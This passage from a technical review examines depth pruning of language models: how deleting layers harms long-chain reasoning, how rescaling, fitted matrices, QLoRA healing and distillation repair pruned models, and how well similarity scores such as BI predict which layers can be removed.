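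With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still gained from longer thinking, and on GPQA Diamond it came close to the intact model or slightly beat it. With two or three layers removed, its accuracy dropped sharply and levelled off however long it thought. Pruning hurt the smaller model more, since removing one layer substantially reduced its gains from longer thinking, and with two removed, extra thinking made no difference or lowered accuracy.

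In their introduction, Wang and colleagues say that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24 collapses after ShortGPT removes one layer and is close to zero once 10% of the layers are gone, while its MMLU score declines only gradually. The collapse after one deletion doesn't fit well with their later finding that Qwen3-8B largely kept its sequential scaling after losing one layer. Averaged over the three pruning methods, the model with one layer removed still solved 43% to 48% of the AIME24 problems at the longest limit.

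That range also shows roughly how noisy the results are. The two figures come from the control settings of two experiments, and neither setting penalises repetition, so the results should be the same. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points per run and small differences mean little. The collapse after two or three deletions is much larger than this noise.

More attempts didn't make up for the damage either. Wang and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

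$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With a success probability of $p = 0.1$ per attempt, 32 attempts would give at least one correct answer about 97% of the time. So if pruning only made each attempt less reliable, many attempts should recover most of the lost problems. After pruning, Qwen3-8B gained from repeated attempts on AIME24, but with two or more layers removed it stayed well below the intact model even at $k = 32$. The chance of success on some problems had apparently fallen close to zero.

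Many of the failed chains were loops. In one AIME24 problem, s1.1-7B with one layer removed correctly found that the required prime was 17, but then repeated a statement about divisibility by 17 instead of taking the next step. Wang and colleagues counted an output as a loop if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least ten times. The table gives the share of outputs that looped.

| Model | Intact | ShortGPT, 1 layer | ShortGPT, 2 layers | LaCo, 1 layer | LaCo, 2 layers |
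|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 30% | 83% | 87% | 77% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 40% | 100% | 3% | 10% |

Wang and colleagues report that all three methods severely degraded sequential scaling, even though Qwen3-8B looped no more often after LaCo than the intact model did. They also found that fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the benefit of longer thinking. Both results agree with Shrestha and colleagues' finding on shorter problems that repetition explains only part of the damage.

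Changing how the model picks its tokens didn't help. In Qwen3-8B with one layer removed, a strong penalty on repeated tokens cut AIME24 accuracy from 48% to 12%, and even a mild penalty based on how often a token had appeared cut it from 43% to 16%. The penalties are a rather weak test of whether looping causes the failures, because they also discourage the model from reusing numbers and symbols that a solution has to repeat. Raising the temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. Accuracy was highest at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 and near zero from 2.0 upwards.

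Pruned models also checked their work less. After filtering out the loops, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to count certain behaviours in s1.1-7B's AIME24 solutions. When ShortGPT removed one layer, the average number of verification steps per solution fell from 2.17 to 0.87, the number of times the model went back to revise a step fell from 2.07 to 0.73, and the number of subgoals it set fell from 4.97 to 2.37. Fewer checks would leave more errors in place, but the counts can't show whether the missing checks caused the wrong answers.

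Wang and colleagues removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn and found that nearly all of them mattered for test-time scaling on AIME24. A layer can seem unnecessary on MMLU and still be needed for a long solution. But both of their models belong to the Qwen family, and earlier Qwen models also tolerated the least pruning on MMLU. Reasoning models built on Llama or Mistral might lose less when one or two layers are removed.

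## Can further training or rescaling repair a pruned model?

After a deletion, the next surviving layer receives a vector that is usually too short and points in a slightly wrong direction, because the missing layers would have lengthened and turned it. Suppose they would have changed (10, 0) into (15, 3). The next layer still receives (10, 0), so its input is off by (5, 3), an error of length 5.8. Multiplying the input by 1.53 corrects its length and reduces the error to about 3.0. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the missing 11.3-degree turn, which rescaling can't correct.

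Repairs range from rescaling, which needs no training, to retraining on trillions of tokens.

### Repairs without training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues use rescaling in *Prune & Comp*. Before deleting layer $\ell$, they run the model on a calibration set and estimate how much the layer enlarges the hidden state:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\frac{\|X^{(\ell+1)}_{:,k}\|_1}{\|X^{(\ell)}_{:,k}\|_1}\right]$$

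Here $C$ is the number of entries in a hidden state, and $\|X_{:,k}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of entry $k$ over the tokens. The factor $\alpha$ is therefore the average ratio of an entry's size after the layer to its size before.

Multiplying every hidden state by $\alpha$ would slow the model slightly, so they build the factor into the weights, which adds no computation. They multiply the token embeddings by $\alpha$, along with the matrices that produce the attention and MLP outputs in every layer before the cut. Each of these sublayers normalises its input, so its update is the same as before but multiplied by $\alpha$. The hidden state therefore reaches the cut multiplied by $\alpha$.

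For Llama-3-8B with seven layers removed by BI, rescaling alone lowered average perplexity from 58.43 to 37.39, about as much as rescoring the layers after each deletion. Combining the two lowered it to 27.16 and raised retention on question answering from 83.80% to 87.64%. With five layers removed, MMLU accuracy rose only from 57.64% to 58.98%.

Most published comparisons use the combined method, which can select different layers, so they don't isolate the effect of rescaling. The method also doesn't always help. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used perplexity to choose five layers of Qwen3-8B, the method lowered retention from 91.98% to 89.22%.

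Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, replace the deleted run with a matrix that can correct direction as well as length. Let the rows of $X_{\text{pre}}$ be the hidden states that enter the run in the intact model, and the rows of $X_{\text{post}}$ those that leave it. They choose the matrix $W$ that minimises the total squared error:

$$\|X_{\text{pre}}W - X_{\text{post}}\|_F^2$$

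If we write $W = I + M$, then $M$ predicts the run's combined update from its input. Fitting $M$ is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, computed from 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, $W$ has about 17 million entries, while each deleted layer had over 200 million weights.

Any such $M$ is the sum of a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric matrix $A$. For every row vector $x$, $xAx^\top = 0$, so $A$ only adds vectors at right angles to the stream. In the two models that Yun, Jo and colleagues examined, the antisymmetric part was about as large as the symmetric part. The fitted correction therefore turns the stream considerably, which a single scaling factor can't do.

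The table gives average accuracy on nine tests, none of which requires a written answer. Both models have 32 layers, and every row except the first shows results with seven layers removed. Guessing would score about 36%.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.77% | 63.87% |
| Contiguous run deleted, no repair | 42.60% | 48.01% |
| Contiguous run deleted, *Prune & Comp* | 47.25% | 45.77% |
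| Contiguous run deleted, fitted matrix | 60.01% | 57.80% |
| ShortGPT, no repair | 57.14% | 55.02% |

The fitted matrix recovered most of the loss, while rescaling helped one model and harmed the other. But ShortGPT without repair came within three points of the fitted matrix on both models, so choosing better layers helped nearly as much as repairing a bad choice. With 11 layers deleted, the two selection rules gave identical scores, and the matrix raised Llama's average from 44.68% to 53.92%.

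### Healing with low-rank adapters

Gromov and colleagues repaired their models with further training instead. They used QLoRA, a method that stores the model's weights at 4-bit precision, freezes them, and trains a small correction to each of the chosen weight matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $B$ has eight columns, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Gromov and colleagues trained on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, and each experiment fit on a single 40 GB GPU.

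This training only rewards better next-token prediction. Gromov and colleagues suggest adding a second term to the loss, equal to the squared difference between the hidden state at the join and the one the intact model would have there. This is essentially the error that *Ghosted Layers* minimises. The drawback is that both models must fit in memory during training.

In their most informative control, Gromov and colleagues ignored the similarity scores and deleted the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B except the last. This did badly without healing, but after healing it nearly matched the similarity rule on MMLU and BoolQ. The similarity rule preserved slightly more accuracy before the collapse, while the simple rule perhaps delayed the collapse slightly. The loss curves for the two rules almost coincided.

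On these tests, the similarity score is useful mainly when no training follows. An engineer who plans to heal the model could delete the deepest layers except the last without running the intact model. The choice of layers still matters, since deleting random layers or the shallowest ones did clearly worse even after healing, and the similarity rule and the deepest-layers rule tend to delete many of the same layers.

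Gromov and colleagues call the result strong evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers rather than adding knowledge. The small amount of training supports this interpretation, but the near-tie between the two pruned models doesn't on its own, because during healing both could have learned the same replacement for what they had lost.

### Training on the original model's own answers

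Shrestha and colleagues studied how much a pruned model can recover with one 80 GB GPU and a moderate amount of data. They took two instruction datasets, Alpaca (about 50,000 examples) and Dolci (about 90,000), and replaced the answers with ones generated by the unpruned model. They then trained the pruned model on this data with QLoRA.

With 25% of its layers removed by BI, Llama-3.1-8B recovered to 91.4% retention on seven classification tests and 61.9% on four generative ones in the run with Alpaca prompts. In the run with Dolci prompts, it recovered to 90.3% and 63.4%. Guessing explains little of the gap between classification and generative tests, because correcting the 91.4% for chance lowers it only to about 86%.

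Shrestha and colleagues report that self-generated answers beat Alpaca's original answers by 25.9 points on classification. That comparison may not be controlled, since the retention figures for Alpaca's answers are identical to those they quote elsewhere from another group's work. Replacing Dolci's answers with self-generated ones raised classification retention only from 87.8% to 90.3%, but it raised generative retention from 32.2% to 63.4%. More than half of the generative gain came from XSum, where retention rose from 6.8% to 75.4%. On GSM8K it rose from 46.9% to 75.8%.

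Their results also bear on whether the similarity score still matters after training. The table gives average retention after training on self-generated answers to Dolci prompts, for models with layers deleted either by BI or in reverse order.

| Model | Classification, reverse | Classification, BI | Generative, reverse | Generative, BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.5% | 90.3% | 36.6% | 63.4% |
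| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8% | 80.5% | 26.3% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83.4% | 85.9% | 32.7% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 82.1% | 47.9% | 42.1% |

On generative tests, BI did much better than Shrestha and colleagues' reverse order for three of the four models, so the near-tie that Gromov and colleagues found on MMLU, BoolQ and loss doesn't hold on these tasks. Part of the gap may come from losing the last layer, which reverse order removes first.

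However, BI isn't the best guide for every model. After the same training, Qwen retained 33% of its GSM8K score when the pruned layers were chosen by BI, and 58% when they were chosen by accuracy on GSM8K's training problems.

### Training for the test itself

Shrestha and colleagues tried a more favourable setup to test whether the generative gap was due to general-purpose data or to QLoRA. They had the intact model generate eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem and set some aside for validation, which left about 54,000 training examples. They then trained all the weights of each pruned model on these examples and tested it on GSM8K's test problems.

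Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to a peak of 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Shrestha and colleagues had removed eight layers each from Llama and Mistral by cosine similarity, and seven from Qwen by GSM8K accuracy, so the differences between models partly reflect how the researchers chose the layers.

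These results show that the models didn't fail only because their training data contained too little mathematics. But Llama can recover further than it did in the supposedly favourable test, since it reached 60.1% on GSM8K after QLoRA training on self-generated answers to Dolci prompts. Training on one narrow set of problems may repair less of the general damage than training on varied text.

Shrestha and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K after training on self-generated answers, and this also helped somewhat. With seven layers removed by BI, Qwen's retention rose from 33% to 42% and Mistral's from about 40% to 61%. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply when training continued past 1,500 steps.

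Smaller cuts leave less damage to repair but save less time. With two layers removed, Qwen and Llama kept roughly 85% to 90% of their original performance and ran 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast. Removing a quarter of the layers made them about 1.3 times as fast.

### Distillation on billions of tokens

A company that wants a family of smaller models can do far more training. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, cut Llama-3.1-8B from 32 layers to 16, leaving 4.5 billion parameters. They tested contiguous runs of layers and deleted the run whose removal least reduced accuracy on WinoGrande, rather than using a similarity score.

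They then trained the model, which NVIDIA released as a Minitron model, by distillation on 94 billion tokens. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). At each position, the training minimises

$$\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The student therefore learns how likely every token is, not just which token came next. The 94 billion tokens don't include the roughly 100 billion that Sreenivas and colleagues used beforehand to adapt the teacher to their data.

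For comparison, they made a width-pruned model of the same size, which kept all 32 layers but had smaller hidden states and MLPs. The table gives scores for the base models after distillation and for aligned versions, which had further training on mathematics, code and instructions, plus two rounds of preference optimisation.

| Test | Intact | Half the layers removed | Width-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
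| MMLU, base | 65.3% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K, base | 48.6% | 16.8% | 41.2% |
| GSM8K, aligned | 83.8% | 71.1% | 79.8% |
| HumanEval, aligned | 72.6% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

After distillation alone, the depth-pruned model had lost about two thirds of its GSM8K score. Alignment raised the score to 85% of the intact model's, but on HumanEval, a programming test, the pruned model still reached only 59%. Sreenivas and colleagues note that depth pruning significantly hurt base reasoning and that the gap shrank with instruction tuning. However, the depth-pruned model ran 2.7 times as fast as the original, compared with about 1.8 times for the width-pruned model.

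Shrestha and colleagues trained the released depth-pruned base model on self-generated answers to Dolci prompts, after which it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. On their single-digit arithmetic test, intact Llama-3.1-8B scored 58% and the pruned model 13%, close to chance. Distillation and further training didn't restore this ability. They treat the case as only suggestive, because the cut, the choice of layers, the data and the training all differ from their own experiments, and they note that the released model hadn't gone through alignment. After alignment the model scored 71.1%, so a model with half its layers missing can still learn to solve most GSM8K problems, but with a much more elaborate training process.

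Better distillation might also have helped. Sreenivas and colleagues matched only the teacher's outputs, whereas the earlier *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which introduced the Minitron method, recommends matching the teacher's intermediate states as well when many layers are removed. The same paper recommends width pruning over depth pruning for models of up to 15 billion parameters.

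### Industrial models that recovered reasoning

Mistral AI's technical report *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a more successful case. The company pruned Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion and retrained it by distillation, then repeated the process to get models of 8 and 3 billion. The original model was the teacher each time. Training used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, at least 3,000 times as many as Gromov and colleagues used for healing, but far fewer than the 15 trillion the report gives for Llama 3.

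Mistral AI divided the length of each layer's output by the length of its input and kept the layers with the highest ratios. This score measures only the change in length, unlike BI, which measures only the change in direction. The three models have 40, 34 and 26 layers, so at least the last two rounds of pruning removed layers. Mistral AI also reduced the models' width. The table gives results for the base models.

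| Test | Original, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |

All three models beat the original on MATH, and the 8B model nearly equalled it on programming. Knowledge recovered less well, and scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions fell at every step. Gromov and colleagues saw the reverse in Llama-2-70B, where MMLU scores held up after pruning but GSM8K scores did not. With enough training, a pruned model can evidently become good at mathematics again, but the loss of facts may depend more on how many parameters remain.

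The smaller models outscored their teacher on MATH, so their scores can't reflect recovery alone. The new training data probably helped. Sreenivas and colleagues also thought training data was a likely reason that their width-pruned version of Mistral NeMo 12B beat its teacher on GSM8K, by 58.5% to 55.7%. Because Mistral AI pruned depth and width together, its results don't show how much of the damage came from deleting layers or how much of that damage the training repaired.

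The smallest model was still somewhat unstable. When Mistral AI fine-tuned this 3B model on reasoning examples, its output became verbose and repetitive, and sometimes never ended. Distillation from a larger reasoning model reduced the problem. Pruning could be the cause, since pruned models often fall into such loops, but so could the model's small size.

With budgets this large, a small model could also learn much of its ability from scratch. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares training from scratch with pruning and retraining, using the Minitron method of depth pruning. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens, pruned to half its size, and then trained on another 50 billion tokens. Its final loss was 2.54, compared with 2.64 for a model of the pruned size trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. A third model, trained from scratch at that size on 250 billion tokens, had the lowest loss,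 2.49. Pruning was useful when the larger model already existed, but a new model trained on the same 50 billion tokens could do most of what the retrained model could. Good results after this much retraining are therefore weak evidence that the deleted layers were unnecessary in the original model.

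## How well does a low score predict that a layer can be removed?

An engineer who can do only limited retraining has to choose layers whose removal does little harm beforehand. A similarity score helps only if deleting low-scoring layers does less damage than deleting high-scoring ones.

When Men and colleagues introduced BI, they deleted one layer at a time, measured perplexity, and plotted it against the deleted layer's BI. They reported a positive correlation but gave no coefficient.

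BI also takes little compute and needs no labelled data. When Hinostroza and colleagues used cosine similarity to choose a quarter of the layers of Llama-3-8B to remove, the whole process took about nine minutes on one GPU. Methods that test the effect of each deletion took more than four and a half hours.

BI has also beaten a more elaborate measure. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use a single number to summarise how many distinct hidden states a model passes through. For a model with $L$ layers, it is

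$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the hidden states after layers $i$ and $j$. In other words, it is one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. Effective depth equals $L$ if the hidden states at different depths are unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. It is small in every large model they measured, but this doesn't mean that most layers are idle. Even if every layer added an update unrelated to all the others, effective depth would stay below 2, because each hidden state contains all the earlier updates.

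They ranked individual layers by how much effective depth changes when each one is left out. They then deleted layers in the order given by this ranking or by BI, and measured perplexity on web text.

| Model | Ranking | Intact | 2 layers removed | 6 removed | 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BI | 4.6 | 5.8 | 18.5 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Effective depth | 4.6 | 662 | 89,183 | 487,295 |
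| OLMo-2-1B | BI | 6.5 | 17.9 | 2,021 | 16,091 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Effective depth | 6.5 | 1,322 | 190,276 | 2,768,762 |

Gahtan and colleagues conclude that BI is better than effective depth for choosing which layers to remove, and they don't propose effective depth as a pruning method. They report no comparison with a random ranking, so the result shows only that BI is much better than a very poor alternative.

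Their other test was less favourable to BI. They tried deleting the one, two, four, six and eight lowest-BI layers from each of eight models, and recorded the largest of these numbers that didn't raise perplexity by more than 10%. It was two for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, and one for four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In OLMo-2-1B and Pythia-1.4B, deleting even one layer exceeded the limit. Perplexity is a stricter test than MMLU, but by this standard very few low-scoring layers can be removed.

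### Why a low score is no guarantee

One might hope that a layer is safe to delete if its score is low enough. Hinostroza and colleagues proved that this is false, in a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. Take any set of labelled texts, all different from each other, and any small number $\epsilon$ above zero. Their theorem states that there is a decoder-only transformer with these properties:

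- It labels every text correctly.
- One of its middle layers has a BI of exactly $\epsilon$, and all its other layers have a higher BI.
- Without that layer, it labels every text wrongly.

The proof relies on later layers amplifying a small change, and on some dimensions of the hidden state having no effect on the answer. A toy model shows how these combine. It has to answer yes or no, and every hidden state starts as (100, 0, 0). Layer A writes 1 into the second coordinate if the answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Layer C then writes 100 into the third coordinate, which no layer uses, whatever the question. A later layer reads the sign of the second coordinate and writes the answer in large numbers.

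| Layer | Input, if the answer is yes | Output | BI | Accuracy without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 0, 0) | (100, 1, 0) | 0.00005 | 50% |
| C | (100, 1, 0) | (100, 1, 100) | 0.29 | 100% |

Removing layer A leaves the second coordinate at 0 for every question, so the model can do no better than chance, whereas removing layer C changes none of the answers. Yet A's BI is almost 6,000 times lower than C's, so an engineer who went by BI would delete A first. Raising the first coordinate from 100 to 1,000 would lower A's BI to 0.0000005, and raising it further would lower the BI even more, without making the layer any less important.

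In the toy model, deleting A reduces accuracy to chance. The proof lowers it to zero by adding a weak signal for a wrong answer. In the intact model, the amplified signal for the right answer outweighs this weak signal. After the deletion, there is no signal for the right answer to amplify, so the model outputs the wrong one. The unused dimension is there to raise the scores of the other layers. One layer writes a large number into it and a later layer erases that number, so each turns the hidden state by nearly a right angle.

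Hinostroza and colleagues built this worst case by hand. Each text is a single token whose embedding already identifies its label, and the attention sublayers add nothing. Training is very unlikely to produce such a model, so the theorem can't show how often a low-scoring layer is essential in practice. It does rule out any threshold below which every layer is safe to remove. A guarantee would also require a limit on how much later layers can amplify a change, and that limit can't be worked out from one layer's input and output.

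Both conditions are plausible in trained models. Hinostroza and colleagues point out that much of what a language model computes is irrelevant to any one task. And a later attention head may well depend on a short vector.

### Scores and damage in trained models

Hinostroza and colleagues tested the score by deleting single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, three open models with 32 layers each. They measured accuracy on ten datasets. Six were multiple-choice tests, including HellaSwag and PIQA. The other four contained web text, code, mathematics and instructions, and the model had to predict the last token of each sample.

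The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy after its deletion was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The negative sign means that deleting layers with higher scores tended to cause larger losses, as we would expect if the score is useful. But the relation is weak. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit on the score explains about 21% of the variation in accuracy change in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

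These figures cover only the 28 middle layers. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and the last two, which they describe as clear outliers, trivially identifiable as relevant. Excluding them probably lowers the correlation a lot, because layers that have high scores and cause heavy damage when removed pull it up. For example, if score and damage had a correlation of 0.15 (ignoring the sign) across the middle layers, adding four layers that lie five standard deviations above the middle layers' average on both would raise the correlation across all 32 to 0.79.

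This may partly explain why Men and colleagues found a positive relation with perplexity, if their plot includes the ends of the stack. For pruning, though, leaving out the ends is reasonable, because an engineer can protect the first and last layers without calculating anything and needs a score mainly to choose among the layers in between.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by score and by the accuracy actually lost when each was removed, separately for each model and dataset. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. A random ranking would be wrong in 27 of 28 cases, or 96.4%, so hardly any method could do well on this measure. Removing any one of many middle layers probably also lowers accuracy by about the same amount, which makes their exact order partly noise. Even when they ignored small differences, the ranks differed in 53.6% of cases. They don't report how often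 a random ranking would make errors of that size.

For pruning, it matters more whether a low-scoring layer can do serious harm when it goes. To measure this, they define a layer's relevance as

$$R = 1 - \frac{\max(a_{-\ell} - r,\,0)}{a - r}$$

where $a$ is the intact model's accuracy, $a_{-\ell}$ its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ the accuracy of guessing, which $a$ must exceed. This is one minus the corrected retention, except that a result below chance counts as chance. A relevance of 0 means no loss, 1 means a fall to chance, and a negative value means that the model improved.

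Layer 16 of OLMo has a low cosine score on all ten datasets, but deleting it removes 66% of the model's accuracy on average, presumably after correction for chance, and reduces accuracy to chance level on the challenging set of ARC. The problem is milder in Pythia, where layers 17 to 31 all look nearly irrelevant by cosine similarity, but deleting some of them significantly lowers accuracy.

Hinostroza and colleagues interpret layer 16 as a real example of the amplification in their proof. Deleting the layer shows that the score failed to identify it as important, but not why. Checking whether later layers amplify layer 16's contribution would require tracing it through the rest of the model. Layer 16 might instead change the length of the hidden state considerably, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

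The score also does not track changes in a layer's importance during training. Across training checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia, the accuracy lost by deleting a given layer fluctuated erratically, while the cosine scores mostly stayed steady or rose gradually.

### Choosing layers by the accuracy they cost

If the score is such a weak guide, the obvious alternative is to measure the damage directly. Hinostroza and colleagues compared their accuracy criterion, which repeatedly removes the layer that costs the least accuracy on a set of calibration questions, with several others on Llama-3-8B:

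- The perplexity criterion works the same way but removes the layer whose deletion raises perplexity least.
- Output similarity compares the model's final output with and without a layer, and removes the layer that changes it least.
- The Taylor method uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change. It adds up $|w\,\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w|$ over all weights $w$ in a layer, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. This is a linear estimate of the effect of setting each weight to zero, and may be poor for a change as large as deleting a whole layer.

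Every method removed 25% of the model without healing and updated its measurements after each deletion. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. The intact model averages 70.0%, and guessing would score about 34%. The first column of results comes from pruning the model separately for each test, using that test's own training questions. The other two come from pruning it once, using either a mixture of all eight training sets or C4, a collection of web text. Running times are averages over four calibration sets.

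| Criterion | Test's own questions | Mixture of all eight | Web text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 65.0% | 50.2% | 4.6 hours |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5% | 60.1% | 59.7% | 9 minutes |
| Output similarity (cosine) | 57.6% | 56.2% | 59.2% | 4.8 hours |
| Perplexity | 54.9% | 47.1% | 52.7% | 4.6 hours |
| Taylor | 52.4% | 56.1% | 56.2% | 10.4 hours |

Choosing layers by accuracy on the test's own questions gives a corrected retention of 93%, compared with 71% for cosine similarity. More than half of this gap comes from MMLU and BoolQ. On BoolQ, the model pruned by accuracy scored 84.0%, slightly above the intact model's 82.0%. The model pruned by cosine similarity scored 66.3%, not much better than always answering "yes". On Mistral-7B, the average score fell from 70.2% to 67.0% when layers were chosen by accuracy and to 58.0% when they were chosen by cosine similarity.

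The accuracy criterion has an advantage here because it uses labelled questions of the same kind as the test. When Hinostroza and colleagues calibrated on web text instead, the accuracy criterion dropped from first place to last. Cosine similarity scored around 60% with every calibration set. Measuring accuracy on the intended task is clearly better when an engineer knows what that task is, but cosine similarity was the best and fastest of these methods for a general-purpose model with no suitable set of questions.

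The perplexity criterion also tests every deletion and takes just as long, but it did worse than cosine similarity in all three settings. Directly measuring the effect of a deletion therefore isn't enough if one measures the wrong effect. The exception was MMLU when the researchers calibrated on its own training questions. There, the perplexity criterion preserved 59.0% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for cosine similarity.

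Choosing layers by output similarity worked no better than choosing them by cosine similarity in any of the three settings, and neither did using two variants based on other measures of the change in output. Output similarity compares outputs after all later layers have run, so it includes any amplification and should avoid the failure in the theorem. The results therefore suggest that missed amplification isn't the main reason cosine similarity is a poor guide to which layers to remove. One likely reason output similarity did no better is that deleting a layer can change the output in many ways that don't affect whether the answer is right.

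### Layers that are only safe to remove alone

The results so far come from measuring the remaining layers again after every deletion. Hinostroza and colleagues also tried measuring each layer once, in the otherwise intact model, and then removing together the quarter of layers that measured as least important. With this method, the accuracy criterion lost most of its advantage over cosine similarity. Averaged over the eight tests, their results give an accuracy of 60.6% for the accuracy criterion and 59.9% for cosine similarity.

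So even a direct measurement of the damage from removing each layer alone is a poor guide to which eight layers can be removed together. Suppose two layers write the same necessary signal. Deleting either one does no harm because the other still supplies it, so both seem removable, but deleting both breaks the model. Measuring again after the first deletion would show that the remaining layer had become essential.

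In Mistral-7B on the mathematics dataset, layer 17 was moderately important at first but became highly important after the researchers removed some later layers. With a quarter of the layers gone, accuracy was 44% when they remeasured importance after each removal and 22% when they measured it only once. Remeasuring still doesn't guarantee the best combination of layers to remove, because the method never restores a layer it has removed.

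Cosine scores change much less as layers are removed, and in these experiments the scores of later layers only went up. Rescoring by cosine similarity therefore selected nearly the same layers as scoring once, and did not show when a remaining layer had become essential.

Testing every deletion takes a lot of compute for large models. Scoring all $N$ layers on $T$ calibration samples takes $T$ runs of the model with cosine similarity and $N \times T$ with the accuracy criterion. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of Llama-3-70B would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two H100 GPUs, depending on the calibration set. They found that about 500 samples gave much the same results as 3,000, which helps limit the compute needed.

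Healing makes the extra effort of using the accuracy criterion less worthwhile for moderate cuts. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned the pruned models for each test on that test's training questions. Average accuracy was then 73.2% with the accuracy criterion and 72.6% with cosine similarity. They call random selection competitive at this cut, but it averaged only 62.7%, with 34.6% on MMLU. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose which stage of training to report.

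With half the layers removed, the criterion used to choose them affected accuracy even after healing. Scores corrected for chance averaged 42.2% with the accuracy criterion, 31.2% with cosine similarity and 20.5% with random selection. The difference was largest on MMLU, where the model pruned by accuracy scored 55.5% and the one pruned by cosine similarity scored 26.1%, about the same as guessing.

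### Adding the size of the update

Chen and colleagues take a cheaper route in *SimDiff*. They combine BI with a measure of how large a layer's update is:

$$I = \alpha\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\mathrm{BI}}{2}$$

Here $D$ is the size of the update and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. In one variant, MSSD, $D$ is the average squared length of the update. In the other, MASD, $D$ is the average absolute change per entry of the hidden state, which depends less on a few extreme values. The method removes the layers with the lowest $I$ first.

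This corrects BI's insensitivity to changes in length. Consider a layer that turns (10, 0) into (20, 0) and another that turns (10, 0) into (10, 2). BI alone would remove the layer that doubles its input first, because it scores 0 and the other scores 0.019. With MSSD and $\alpha = 0.5$, the doubling layer scores 0.500 and the other scores 0.496, so the other would be removed first. However, the formula hardly distinguishes between large updates, because the first fraction is above 0.9999 for any $D$ of 10 or more.

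Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ by pruning the model with different values and keeping the one that gives the lowest perplexity on 100 samples of Wikipedia text. SimDiff therefore partly tests deletions directly too. It should still take far less computation than testing every layer, because it compares only a few candidate models.

The table gives average retention on eight multiple-choice tests for Llama-3.1-8B without healing. Guessing would give about 54% retention. The last column shows results for the method in *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which ranks layers by the entropy of the hidden states, a measure of their information content.

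| Layers removed | ShortGPT | SimDiff (MSSD) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% | 90.2% | 80.2% |
| 6 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 77.4% |
| 8 | 58.6% | 78.1% | 74.4% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| 12 | 61.6% | 61.8% | 62.6% |

With up to six layers removed, BI does as well as SimDiff and clearly better than entropy. With eight removed, BI drops sharply, while the other two decline only gradually. With twelve removed, all three are close, though the MASD variant of SimDiff does slightly better, at 65.7%. Yang and colleagues report that entropy beats cosine similarity, but in this comparison that holds only for the larger cuts.

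The number of layers removed can't fully explain the collapse at eight, because the model did slightly better with ten removed. Those ten should include the same eight, since ShortGPT scores the layers only once. More likely, the model depended on the seventh or eighth layer on the list, at least once the others had been removed.

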